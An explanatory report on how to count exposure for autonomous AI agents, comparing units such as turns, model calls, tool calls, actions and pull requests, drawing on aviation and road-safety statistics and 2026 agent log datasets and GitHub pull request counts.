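# Counting agent actions and tool calls as exposure for autonomous AI systems

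## What is exposure, and what is there to count when an AI system acts?

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a system could fail. Safety researchers divide the number of failures by exposure to get a failure rate. Aviation analysts mostly count flights, road researchers often count kilometres driven, and reliability engineers count the times a machine has to start. For an AI chatbot, the usual count is conversations or messages. Exposure is harder to count for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. One request from a person can set off a long series of steps, and some of those steps change files, accounts or other people's systems.

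The arithmetic is short. Wundersitz and Hutchinson (2008), in *Identifying and improving exposure measures*, a review of road safety data, write the number of crashes as a rate multiplied by exposure. The same relation holds for any system:

expected failures = exposure × failure rate

Airlines flew 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 1.32 accidents per million flights, according to the *Safety Report* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Multiplying the two gives 51, the number of accidents IATA recorded. This adds no information about a past year, because the rate is calculated from the number of accidents. The multiplication becomes useful for forecasting when the number of flights and the accident rate move in different directions.

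Suppose an AI system fails on one occasion in 10,000 and is used on a million occasions a year. The expected number of failures is 100 a year. If the developer halves the failure rate to one in 20,000 while use grows tenfold to ten million occasions, expected failures rise to 500 a year, even though each occasion is safer. To keep expected failures at 100, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate tenfold.

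Multiplying a failure rate by exposure only makes sense if both use the same unit. A failure rate per conversation, for example, cannot be multiplied by a count of file edits. So anyone measuring an agent's exposure must first specify what they are counting.

### From one request to a pull request

When an agent runs, software sends the user's request to the model, along with the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns text, instructions to use tools, or both. The software carries out the instructions, sends the results back to the model, and repeats this until the model returns an output with no tool instructions.

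Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, walks through a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The first output from the model is an instruction to run the tests, and three fail. The second asks for two files, the code and its tests. The third contains an edit to the code and an instruction to run the tests again, and this time all three pass. The fourth is a sentence telling the user that the bug is gone. Here is that job in each of the units that someone might count:

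| Unit | What it is | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User request | A message from a person asking for something | 1 |
| Turn | Everything the agent does between the user's message and the point where it stops | 1 |
| Model call | One request to the model and the output it returns | 4 |
| Tool call | One instruction from the model to outside software | 5 |
| Action | A tool call that changes something outside the model | 1 (the edit) |
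| Session | A series of turns on one piece of work | 1 |
| Pull request | A proposed change to a software project, open to review before anyone merges it | 0 |

The units nest, but not in a fixed ratio. The four model calls produced one, two, two and zero tool calls. The job ended without a pull request because nobody asked for one. If the user had then asked for one, the session would have gained a second turn, with more model calls and at least one more action. A larger pull request can include work from several sessions.

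Counting actions requires judgement. Anthropic's software separates tools that only read, which may run in parallel, from tools that modify state, which run one at a time to avoid conflicts. It puts the shell tool that ran the tests in the state-changing group, which is reasonable because a shell command can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. The example therefore contains three actions if counted by type of tool, but only one if counted by effect, provided the tests left no changes behind. Anyone working from logs that show only tool names would count three.

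The number of model calls is weak evidence of what an agent did. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, describes a user who asks how a feature works in a codebase. The agent searches the code, reads some files, reads some more, and answers. This takes four model calls, the same as the repair of auth.ts, but no actions.

The word "turn" has two meanings, which matters when reading published figures. GitHub and Anthropic use it in their developer documentation for a single model call, so the repair job takes four turns. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, measures a turn from when Claude starts working to when it stops, so the same job takes one turn. The table and the text that follows use the longer meaning.

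### Why the conversation stops working as a unit

For a chatbot, the conversation is an acceptable unit of exposure. A model without tools can only produce text, and most of that text has no effect until a person reads it. A wrong dose or a faulty line of code does harm when somebody acts on it. The person's messages also separate one occasion for harm from the next. The unit is still rough, because long conversations hold more chances for a bad answer than short ones, and some text can hurt a reader directly.

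An agent's actions take effect before the user reads about them. In the example, the file has already changed by the time the user reads that the tests pass. The amount an agent does between two human messages also varies widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in the months before February 2026. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand was therefore at least sixty times as long as the median turn, but a count of user messages weights them equally.

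People can approve each of an agent's actions, which arguably makes the agent not so different from a chatbot. Claude Code works this way by default, but users turn the approvals off as they gain experience. Anthropic found full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions, and in over 40% among those who had reached 750. On its public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude made the classifications and tended to report human involvement where there was none. Involvement is lower on complex tasks partly because approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows.

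Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they are still paying attention. But an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, and anything it did before then counts as exposure.

Some agent work has no conversation to count. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes runs that start on a schedule or in response to an event, with no human present in real time. Logs can also contain user messages written by software. When GitHub's agent is in autonomous mode and stops without marking the task as complete, the software inserts a message in the user's place urging it to continue, and the loop starts again. Counting user messages in such a run would overstate how often a person was involved and miss most of what the agent did.

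### How the unit changes the answer in other fields

Aviation researchers have argued for decades about how to count exposure. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for measure*, compared nine measures of airline safety then in use, some per flight, some per hour and some per mile. He started from the premise that a passenger's risk of death on a flight hardly depends on the flight's length. Of 15 fatal accidents on scheduled US domestic jet flights between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. The flights that crashed averaged 626 miles, against about 750 for all such flights. So a trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is roughly three times as risky as the nonstop flight. Measured per mile or per hour, the two trips would appear about equally risky, because the miles and the hours in the air are practically the same.

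The reason is that accidents are concentrated around takeoff and landing. Takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6% of flight time but account for around 70% of accidents that destroy the aircraft, according to figures in the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a US government review. Per minute, those phases are more than thirty times as dangerous as the rest of the flight.

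The choice of exposure unit can make one group of airlines look much worse than another. In one year of preliminary US data from the Flight Safety Foundation, scheduled commuter flights had 0.714 accidents per 100,000 departures and the larger airlines had 0.314, a ratio of 2.3. Per 100,000 flight hours, the rates were 1.303 and 0.162, a ratio of eight. The accidents are the same in both comparisons, but the ratio is larger per hour because commuter flights were shorter. The figures imply that they averaged a little over half an hour, compared with nearly two hours for the larger airlines. The choice can also reverse a ranking. In statistics from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, passenger charters had the highest fatal accident rate in commercial aviation per hour flown, but commercial freight had a higher rate than charters per departure.

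Reliability engineers often measure one machine's exposure in two units, such as demands and hours. Idaho National Laboratory publishes failure data for US nuclear plants, whose emergency diesel generators must start when outside power fails and then keep running. Between 2006 and 2020, the generators failed to start 136 times in 61,363 demands, or about 0.2% per demand. After the early part of a run, they failed 155 times in 137,584 hours, or about 0.1% per hour. At that hourly rate, a full day of running carries about twelve times the risk of the start, so counting only starts would miss most of the risk.

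Agents plausibly fail in both ways. Each deletion carries a risk of deleting the wrong file, while the risk of losing an instruction builds up over a session. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

No unit of exposure has worked well for road traffic. Rates per mile make people who drive little, many of them young or elderly, look more dangerous than they are. This is because short trips tend to be on crowded city streets, while high-mileage drivers spend more of their time on highways, where driving is simpler. Rates per hour are flawed because a fast driver covers the same distance in less time, so speeding reduces the measured exposure and can appear to prevent crashes.

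Another problem with traffic counts is that the failure rate does not always stay constant as exposure grows. Wundersitz and Hutchinson describe a site with four times the traffic of another but only twice the crashes. Either the busier site is safer per vehicle, or vehicles are the wrong thing to count. In both cases, multiplying the quieter site's crash rate by the busier site's traffic would predict twice as many crashes as occurred.

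### What a good unit has to do

Barnett's case for counting flights rests on a test that also applies in other fields, which is that each unit should carry roughly the same chance of the harm in question. Flights come close to passing this test for passenger deaths, but miles do not. A 1982 definition, one of several collected by the US highway agency, the FHWA, treats exposure as a trial in the sense of probability theory, which results in either an accident or no accident. *Some implications of an event based definition of exposure* applies this idea literally and proposes counting events that could turn into an accident, such as two road users coming close to each other, instead of distance. An agent's action is an event of this kind, but a model call that leads only to reading or more text usually is not.

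The best unit to count depends on the harm in question. If the worry is that an agent changes or deletes something it should have left alone, actions are the closest fit. User requests are a poor fit, since a request may lead to no actions or to a great many. If the worry is faulty code getting into a product, the pull request may be the better unit, because a reviewer accepts or rejects the work there. But counting pull requests would be useless for harm done earlier, such as a command that wiped a database before any pull request existed. If the worry is that an agent reads private data it should not have opened, a count of actions is too narrow, because the reading is itself the harm.

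Blocked tool calls are hard to classify. When a permission rule stops a call, nothing outside the model changes, so no action has taken place, but the attempt may be exactly what a safety team wants to know about. Wundersitz and Hutchinson point out that road researchers have the same problem with near misses. A near miss can count as a sign of danger, which puts it in the numerator of a rate, or as an opportunity for a crash, which puts it in the denominator. An analyst of agents has to choose one of these treatments for blocked calls and use it consistently.

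Publishing every count side by side would not settle the matter. Barnett was wary of doing this in aviation because readers who combine measures built on contradictory assumptions do not get a sound overall impression.

Even actions pass the test only roughly, because they carry different risks. Editing a file on the user's own computer and sending an email to a customer each count as one action, but they are not equally risky. Combining different kinds of action can even reverse a comparison. Wundersitz and Hutchinson give an invented example with two driving conditions, A and B, in two districts. Condition A has the lower crash rate in both districts, 2.0 against 3.0 in one and 1.0 against 1.5 in the other. With the districts combined, A has the higher rate, 1.9 against 1.6, because nearly all of its driving took place in the more dangerous district. Similarly, a newer version of an agent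 could fail less often than the older one both when editing files and when sending messages, yet have a higher failure rate per action overall, if messages fail more often than edits and people trust the newer version with more of them. A fair comparison would require a separate count for each kind of action.

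## How does one request turn into hundreds of model calls and actions?

Repairing auth.ts took five tool calls. A larger job can take hundreds, even if the user's request is just as short, because the software keeps calling the model until an output contains no tool instructions. The number of rounds depends on the results of earlier tool calls, and the user does not set it in advance.

### The loop, one round at a time

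A model keeps no memory between calls, so in each round the software must resend the whole history, including the results of earlier tool calls. The model returns a short output, usually with one tool instruction.

A request takes many rounds because each round is small. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about eight months of logs from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median model call carried about 119,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of history and produced 214 new ones, enough for a command or a small edit. The agent usually needs the result before it can take the next step. For example, it cannot choose which line to change before it has read the file.

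The history grows with each round. Deep Research, a Microsoft 365 agent, answers questions by running a long series of searches through a company's information. Arya, Bari and colleagues found in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) that its median input grew from about 9,800 tokens at the start of a session to 68,000 by the thirtieth model call.

Only the first model call in a turn follows directly from something a person typed. If a turn contains *m* model calls on average, the agent's loop triggers a share of 1 − 1/*m* of all calls. Deep Research averages 9.38 model calls per turn, so its share is 89%. Microsoft's Enterprise Chat, which also uses tools but in shorter loops, averages 2.49, so its share is 60%. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers one week of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026. The sample has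 761 million model calls in 95 million turns, or eight per turn, and the agent initiated 87% of the calls. In *CacheWise* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, model calls that follow a tool result outnumber those that follow a user's message by 20 to 1 at the median.

The loop can distort statistics about what people use AI for. Anthropic (2026) noted in its March Economic Index report that Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls, which the report's analysis labels as separate tasks.

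### What adds to the count

Errors can add rounds. A tool call can fail because a file has moved, a command contains a typo or a server doesn't respond. The error message is added to the history, and the model often tries again. Liu and colleagues found tool failures in 9% of Copilot turns, and the retries that followed raised computation by up to four times. The number of calls presumably rose by less, because each retry also processes a longer history. Retries are most dangerous when the first attempt worked but the confirmation never arrived, because the agent may then send the same email or payment twice.

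Test-and-fix cycles look similar in a log, but the fault is in the code rather than the tools. The repair of auth.ts needed only one edit, but each failed attempt would have added another edit and another test run. A bug that took ten attempts would have required 23 tool calls, including ten edits, instead of five.

A model can also put several tool instructions into one output, as when the agent asked for two files at once. This adds few tool calls in coding. Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call, and only four at the 99th percentile. Copilot's 775 million tool calls average about 1.02 per model call. Excluding the last model call of each turn, which requests no tools, raises this to about 1.16. The ratio was higher for a wider mix of work in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, where Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran ten agent applications on 4,641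 benchmark requests, ranging from document search to machine-learning research. They counted 64,924 model calls and 118,274 tool calls, or 1.8 tool calls per model call.

Subagents can add far more calls. An agent hands part of its task to a subagent, which gets its own instructions and runs its own loop before reporting back. The parent may start the subagent with a single tool call, while the subagent makes dozens that an analyst who reads only the parent's log will miss. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents working on GitHub, delegation accounts for under 3% of tool calls, even when counted with planning, memory, browser use and anything else in the same residual category.

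The parts of a divided task do not always run at the same time. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.7 million model calls on a general-purpose agent platform at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. Where the work branched, only 0.225% of pairs of sibling calls overlapped in time, so most branches on that platform added to the count without running in parallel.

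Finally, some turns start on a schedule or in response to an event, without a new request from a person. On the Ant Group platform, 35.8% of tasks began this way. They were smaller than the tasks users started, with 16 model calls at the 99th percentile compared with 39. But many repeat at short intervals. Half of the recurring tasks belonged to groups with a typical gap of five and a half minutes or less. A job that runs every five and a half minutes runs about 260 times a day. At the platform's median of two model calls per task, it makes over 500 model calls a day, all of which may result from one person setting it up once.

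Automatic messages also make it harder to say what "one request" is. *TraceDance* (2026) reports that sessions with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, averaged 10.7 input messages, of which people wrote only 3.3. The software generated the rest, including reminders and "heartbeats", which are scheduled messages that start the agent up again. OpenClaw made an average of 22.2 tool calls per session, or about two per input message and almost seven per message from a person.

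### The fan-out as a product

Fan-out is the number of model calls or tool calls that one user request sets off. The same arithmetic gives the total for a whole session. For a single agent, it is a product of three numbers:

tool calls = turns × model calls per turn × tool calls per model call

If the agent starts subagents, each of them gets its own product, and the total is the sum:

N = Σᵢ (Tᵢ × Mᵢ × Cᵢ)

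Here *i* runs over the main agent and its subagents, *T* is the number of turns, *M* is the number of model calls per turn and *C* is the number of tool calls per model call. For a subagent, the parent's instruction replaces the user's message, so *T* is often 1. For a single request, *T* is also 1 for the main agent.

Suppose a developer asks for a new command-line option in a program and then sends a series of follow-ups, such as renaming the option, adding a test and updating the documentation. With the averages from Zhu and colleagues, the session has 9.2 turns, with 8.8 model calls per turn and 1.2 tool calls per model call:

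9.2 × 8.8 × 1.2 ≈ 97 tool calls

The directly measured average was 101. If the agent also starts three subagents, and each completes one turn of average length, they add 3 × 1 × 8.8 × 1.2, or about 32 tool calls. This brings the calculated total to 129 tool calls from about nine messages typed by the developer. The number of actions is the number of tool calls multiplied by the share that change something outside the model.

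This multiplication works for averages but not for medians. In the same logs, the median session has one turn and the median turn has two tool calls, but the median session has 25 tool calls, not two. This is because at least half of the sessions consist of a single request, often for a substantial job, while most turns belong to longer sessions, where many are brief follow-ups. Similarly, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's study of Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the first message in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take an experienced person over an hour.

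### How many calls do real requests set off?

Several research groups published large sets of agent logs in 2026. The table below uses the four traces from Zhu, Liu, Zheng and Arya and their colleagues. A dash marks a statistic missing from the published figures.

| System and unit | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex, tool calls per turn | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
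| GitHub Copilot, tool calls per turn | 4 | 7.6 | 21 | – |
| GitHub Copilot, model calls per turn | 4.5 | 6.6 | 15.9 | – |
| Ant Group, model calls per task started by a user | 2 | – | 12 | 39 |
| Ant Group, model calls per task started automatically | 2 | – | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Code and Codex, tool calls per session | 25 | 101.4 | 176 | 1,438 |
| GitHub Copilot, tool calls per session | 13 | 43.6 | 111.4 | – |
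| Deep Research, model calls per session | 13 | 24.6 | – | 160 |

The Copilot figures are not fully consistent. Liu and colleagues report medians of 4.5 model calls and four tool calls per turn in their summary statistics, but a median of three for both in their text. They also report a mean of 6.6 model calls per turn, whereas the week's totals give a mean of eight, possibly because they computed the distributions on a subsample.

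Other datasets give similar averages for coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, apparently counting file reads. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, contains 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about nine per prompt. The Claude Code sessions in *TraceDance* also average about nine tool calls per message written by a person.

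Coding agents seem to average between about eight and eleven tool calls per human message, a fairly narrow range for such different groups of users. Averages per session vary more, from 44 in Copilot and 46 in *AgentLogs* to over 100 in *SWE-chat* and in the logs from Zhu and colleagues. This is partly because some people start a new session for each job, while others keep one open for days.

A single message occasionally leads to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic found that about 2% of the Claude Code sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt. About one session in 270 averaged more than 200, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. Because these are session averages, some single prompts must have led to even more. The study excluded runs in which a program launches Claude Code with no person in the conversation, so it doesn't show how long those chains get.

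### Why is the mean so far above the median?

A turn can have anywhere from zero to thousands of tool calls. In the week before June 11, 2026, about 40% of Codex turns used no tools, according to Johnston and colleagues. A question about how some code works might need one or two file reads, while a request to build a feature can take dozens of edits and test runs. The factors that multiply calls also tend to occur together. A hard task probably brings more errors, failed tests and subagents than an easy one, which pushes the highest counts up further.

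The percentiles from Zhu and colleagues show that tool calls are spread unevenly across turns. Half of all turns have two tool calls or fewer, and together they account for at most 9% of all tool calls. The busiest tenth of turns have at least 30 each and account for at least 35%. Model calls are also spread unevenly across sessions on the Ant Group platform, where the median session has two and the mean is about 12. The busiest 5% of sessions account for 56% of all model calls, an average of about 138 per session, compared with fewer than six for the other 95%.

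Estimates of exposure therefore have to use the mean. Multiplying a million turns by the median of two tool calls gives 2 million calls, but the true total, at the mean of 10.8, is nearly 11 million. A test that contains only typical, short turns also leaves out the turns in which most tool calls take place.

The number of actions per request also depends on the user's expertise and how much they delegate. In Anthropic's data, a prompt from someone who appeared to be a novice at the task typically led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept most decisions about execution to themselves, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. An AI model made these classifications from the transcripts, and expertise may be correlated with other differences between users. But the gap between novices and experts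 remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. If this gap holds elsewhere, exposure per request will grow as people learn to use agents, even if the agents stay the same.

### Why running time is a poor substitute

Running time is easy to record, and Anthropic has published it for Claude Code. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds in the months before February 2026. The 99.9th percentile rose past 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause.

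None of this directly gives a number of actions. A faster model does the same work in less time, and Anthropic sells a mode of one model that generates output two and a half times as fast. Subagents that run simultaneously also make more tool calls per minute. Either change could make turns shorter while exposure stays the same or grows.

Tool calls can take anywhere from milliseconds to hours. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but these made up 85% of total tool running time. A long turn may consist mostly of waiting for one slow test suite. Codex has a tool that it often uses to wait for an earlier command to finish. That tool accounts for about a quarter of the Codex calls with usable timings and three quarters of their total duration. The total duration can also include time spent waiting for a person to approve a command.

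The possible error is large. In these logs, a model call and the tools it set off took about 28 seconds on average, so a 45-minute turn would contain about 95 model calls. But the median model call took only about five seconds to generate, and the median tool time was a tenth of a second. At those speeds, the same turn would contain about 540 model calls.

Average running times are also easily skewed. The mean Copilot turn lasted 396 seconds and the 90th percentile was 392 seconds, so more than nine in ten turns were shorter than the mean.

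### Several agents at once

A person can also have several agents working on separate requests at once. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. They counted agents as running at once when turns in different threads overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Most users outside OpenAI still run one agent at a time. In the week before June 11, 2026, 64% of users on personal plans and 67% of those on business plans never had two running together. Among OpenAI employees the figure was 11%, and nearly 29% had five or more agents running at some point in the week.

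On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent turns a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock and up nearly 88% since April 7. The researchers added overlapping turns together, so the daily total can exceed 24 hours. They also counted pauses of up to 30 minutes as running time, so some of those hours were spent waiting. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the tool and know it unusually well, and running times elsewhere were much lower.

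People are also giving agents bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that an AI classifier estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by the study's publication in June 2026. These are shares of users, not of requests, and they come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. An agent may finish such a task much faster, but bigger tasks probably still need more rounds of the loop, and running them in parallel multiplies the total again.

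If one person ran 1,000 agents for 20 hours, the agents would make around 2.6 million model calls at the average of 28 seconds per round in the logs from Zhu and colleagues. Many of the resulting tool calls would only read information, so the number of actions would be smaller.

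## How many pull requests do coding agents open?

Pull requests are the easiest part of agents' work to count because anyone can see them on public software projects, while most of an agent's tool calls are hidden from outsiders. The largest count comes from GitHub, which hosts more code than any other platform. Agents started 110 million pull requests there in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Over the same six months, agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). GitHub says activity picked up around June, as models improved, agent tools spread and more agents ran in the cloud, but it does not attribute the increase to any one of these.

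### What GitHub counts

GitHub counts a pull request if its first draft came from an agent it can detect, according to Rojas in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). The pull request still counts if a person later rewrote most of the change, but presumably not if a person began the change and an agent finished it. The 40% is a share of pull requests, not of code, so a corrected typo counts as much as a new feature. GitHub describes detected use as a minimum, so the true number could be higher.

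It is less clear whether the 110 million covers private repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). EconoTimes notes that the report's activity totals generally include both public and private repositories, but does not say whether the agent count does.

The size of GitHub's count suggests that it includes private work. If the 110 million pull requests from agents were just over 40% of the total, people and agents together opened at most 275 million in September. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) uses the Coding Agents Index, a daily count of the work that agents visibly sign or open, to measure activity in public projects. In one week of late November, about 1.9 million public pull requests were marked as Claude Code's, and on one day that month these made up 17.5% of all new public pull requests. These figures imply a total of about 11 million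 public pull requests a week, or 47 million in 30 days. That is too few to contain 110 million from agents, so GitHub's count almost certainly includes private work, unless Amplifying's searches miss most public pull requests.

GitHub has a commercial interest in these numbers because its owner, Microsoft, sells coding agents, and GitHub grows when other companies' agents send code to it. But outsiders can't see private repositories, so there is no independent count to replace GitHub's.

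### Does the March figure agree?

A sixth of 110 million is about 18 million, and GitHub executives gave a similar number for March long before the October report. Wallstreetcn's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"* (2026) summarises an April article in The Information, a technology news outlet. According to figures that Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, supplied for that article, agents opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and over 17 million in March 2026. The episode notes for Daigle's later appearance on the podcast AI & I repeat the 17 million figure. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, told Turing Post, "I think in March alone we saw 17 million PRs from agents".

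Daigle's figure is the best of these, as it includes a comparison month and isn't hedged with "I think". The Turing Post interview is the easiest to check because its transcript is public. The difference between 17 and 18 million is only rounding, since 110 divided by 17 is 6.5, which fits "about six times". However, all the sources trace back to GitHub, so their agreement is evidence that the company has counted consistently, but not that it detects every agent.

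Growth sped up after March. The number rose from 4 million to 17 million in six months, doubling about every three months, and then to 110 million in the next six, doubling in a little over two.

If the 18 million agent pull requests in March were 17% of the total, about 90 million others had no agent that GitHub could detect. In September, there were at most 165 million such pull requests. The number would have stayed at 90 million only if the agents' share had been about 55%, which GitHub would be unlikely to describe as "more than 40%". So pull requests without a detectable agent increased too, perhaps by more than half. Some of the increase may come from new programmers who use AI to get started, and some is probably unlabelled agent work.

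The wording of pull requests offers some evidence of unlabelled agent work. The Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026) quotes an analysis that sorted GitHub pull requests since 2025 into eight groups by vocabulary. One group appeared only in 2026, and users of coding agents would recognise its typical words. In the most recent month, that group made up 45% of the pull requests attributed to humans. If the same share applied to everything outside GitHub's agent count, agents would have contributed to about two thirds of all pull requests. That probably overestimates how much code agents write, because people also use AI just to write the description, and they may pick up its vocabulary themselves. The analysis still suggests that GitHub's agent count is well below the true figure.

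### How outsiders detect an agent

Researchers outside GitHub have to infer an agent's involvement from the traces it leaves in public. Most of these traces are attached to the pull request itself or to its commits, the one or more saved sets of changes it contains.

| Trace | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | The agent opens the pull request from an account of its own | Agents that use the developer's account |
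| Branch name | The agent works in a branch, a separate line of changes, whose name starts with a fixed prefix | Branches that people name themselves |
| Commit trailer | The agent adds a line to the commit message that names it as an author | Agents that do not sign, and signatures that people turn off or delete |
| Label or standard text | The agent or a person adds a tag, or the agent puts a set phrase in the description | Descriptions that people rewrite, and projects that do not use the tag |

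Bot accounts are the most reliable of these traces, but they give small totals. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* ranks bot accounts by the pull requests they opened in 30 days. Copilot's agent opened 88,943, Cognition's Devin 2,847, and Google's Jules 2,550. Dependabot, a conventional program that proposes updates to a project's outside components, opened 403,000. Amplifying, which looks for an agent's workflow as well as its bot account, counts 12,900 pull requests from Jules in September 2025 and 230,000 in May 2026. The periods may not match, but even the lower figure is about five times Star History's count.

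Commit trailers identify agents that work through a person's account, but only if the agents sign their commits. In the week of 16 March 2026, Claude Code signed 2.6 million of 57.8 million public commits, or 4.5%, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). All AI coding tools together accounted for about 5%. GitHub's figure for the same month was 17% of pull requests. Missing signatures probably explain part of the gap, though the shares may also differ because one counts commits and the other counts pull requests.

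Companies decide whether their agents sign commits, and they change these decisions. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then about a million commits a month through the spring. If signed commits were taken as a measure of usage, this change would look like a sudden boom. OpenAI's Codex leaves no public mark when it runs from a developer's command line, so Amplifying counts only the pull requests that Codex's cloud service opens. Google's Gemini CLI does not sign by default. Squashing, a common way of merging that combines all the commits of a pull request into one, can remove Claude Code's signature.

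Traces can also disappear without warning. When one signal for Codex stopped working in November 2025, the agent briefly seemed to have vanished from GitHub, until Amplifying found another signal. The same thing may have happened a year later. The index shows nine pull requests from Jules and 170 from Copilot's agent in its latest week of November 2026. A month earlier, Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) listed 27,021 for Jules and 12,966 for Copilot. A measurement fault seems more likely than a real decline, because the counts for two products from different companies fell by about 99% in the same month, although Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real.

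The index is imprecise in other ways too. Its all-time count for Claude Code is 4.2 million pull requests, which is just over two weeks' worth at the latest weekly rate. The all-time count comes from matching standard text in pull request descriptions, which apparently finds far fewer pull requests than the method used for the weekly counts.

Counts based on trailers can also be too high. If one of a pull request's ten commits carries an agent's signature, the whole pull request may be counted as the agent's, even if a person wrote the other nine commits.

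### Why the totals differ by orders of magnitude

Published counts run from under 100,000 to over 100 million. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), among the larger public collections of its time, contains 932,791 pull requests that Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened by 1 August 2025. They came from 72,189 developers and 116,211 repositories. An earlier version of the dataset had about half as many pull requests, 456,535. By September 2026, agents on GitHub were opening roughly 930,000 pull requests every six hours.

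| Count | Period | Pull requests by agents |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, any detectable agent | September 2026 | 110 million |
| GitHub, any detectable agent | March 2026 | about 17 million |
| GitHub, any detectable agent | September 2025 | about 4 million |
| Amplifying, six agents, public only | One week, late November 2026 | about 2.3 million |
| Li and colleagues, five agents | All time to 1 August 2025 | 932,791 |
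| Star History, three bot accounts | 30 days | about 94,000 |

Growth explains most of the difference between *AIDev* and the newest figure. GitHub's own count grew about 27-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. Coverage also matters, because GitHub counted 4 million pull requests in a single month of 2025, more than four times as many as Li and colleagues found for all the months up to August 2025.

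Coverage matters more in late 2026, when the dates are close together. Amplifying's 2.3 million a week comes to about 10 million in 30 days, or one eleventh of GitHub's September count. This gap is roughly the product of two factors. GitHub has about six times as many pull requests in total as public ones, based on estimates of 275 million and 47 million. Agents also account for over 40% of all pull requests in GitHub's data but only about 21% of public ones in Amplifying's, a factor of about two. The second factor may not be entirely due to missing marks, since companies might use agents more in their private projects than volunteers do in public ones. Both factors are rough estimates because the calculation compares September with November.

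The measured share of pull requests involving agents depends on the sample, even when the source is the same. Amplifying found that 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages carried an agent's mark in October 2026, but found 21% in a sample of recent pull requests up to 31 October that did not select by language. The choice of projects also affects the result. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that, in a million repositories AI World considered critical, the share of pull requests with agents named as co-authors rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. Maintainers of critical software may be slower to adopt agents or stricter about what they accept, so this figure should not be used as an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

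GitHub's figure of 110 million is the best available measure of the scale of agents' work, and it is more likely too low than too high. The public datasets are better for studying what happens to individual pull requests, because outsiders can read them.

### Is the pull request a good unit of exposure?

A pull request bundles many actions. Li and colleagues collected more detail on 33,596 agent pull requests in projects that over 100 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked. These contain 88,576 commits and 711,923 file changes, an average of 2.6 commits and 21 file changes per pull request. A file is counted again each time a new commit changes it. The number of tool calls is higher still, since coding sessions average between 44 and over 100 tool calls. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent.

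Pull requests carry very different risks. In the Turing Post interview, Rodriguez said sloppy code is acceptable in prototypes but not in professional software such as a banking app. A count of pull requests gives both the same weight. It also doesn't show how closely anyone supervised the agent, which Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note can range from approving each action to almost no supervision.

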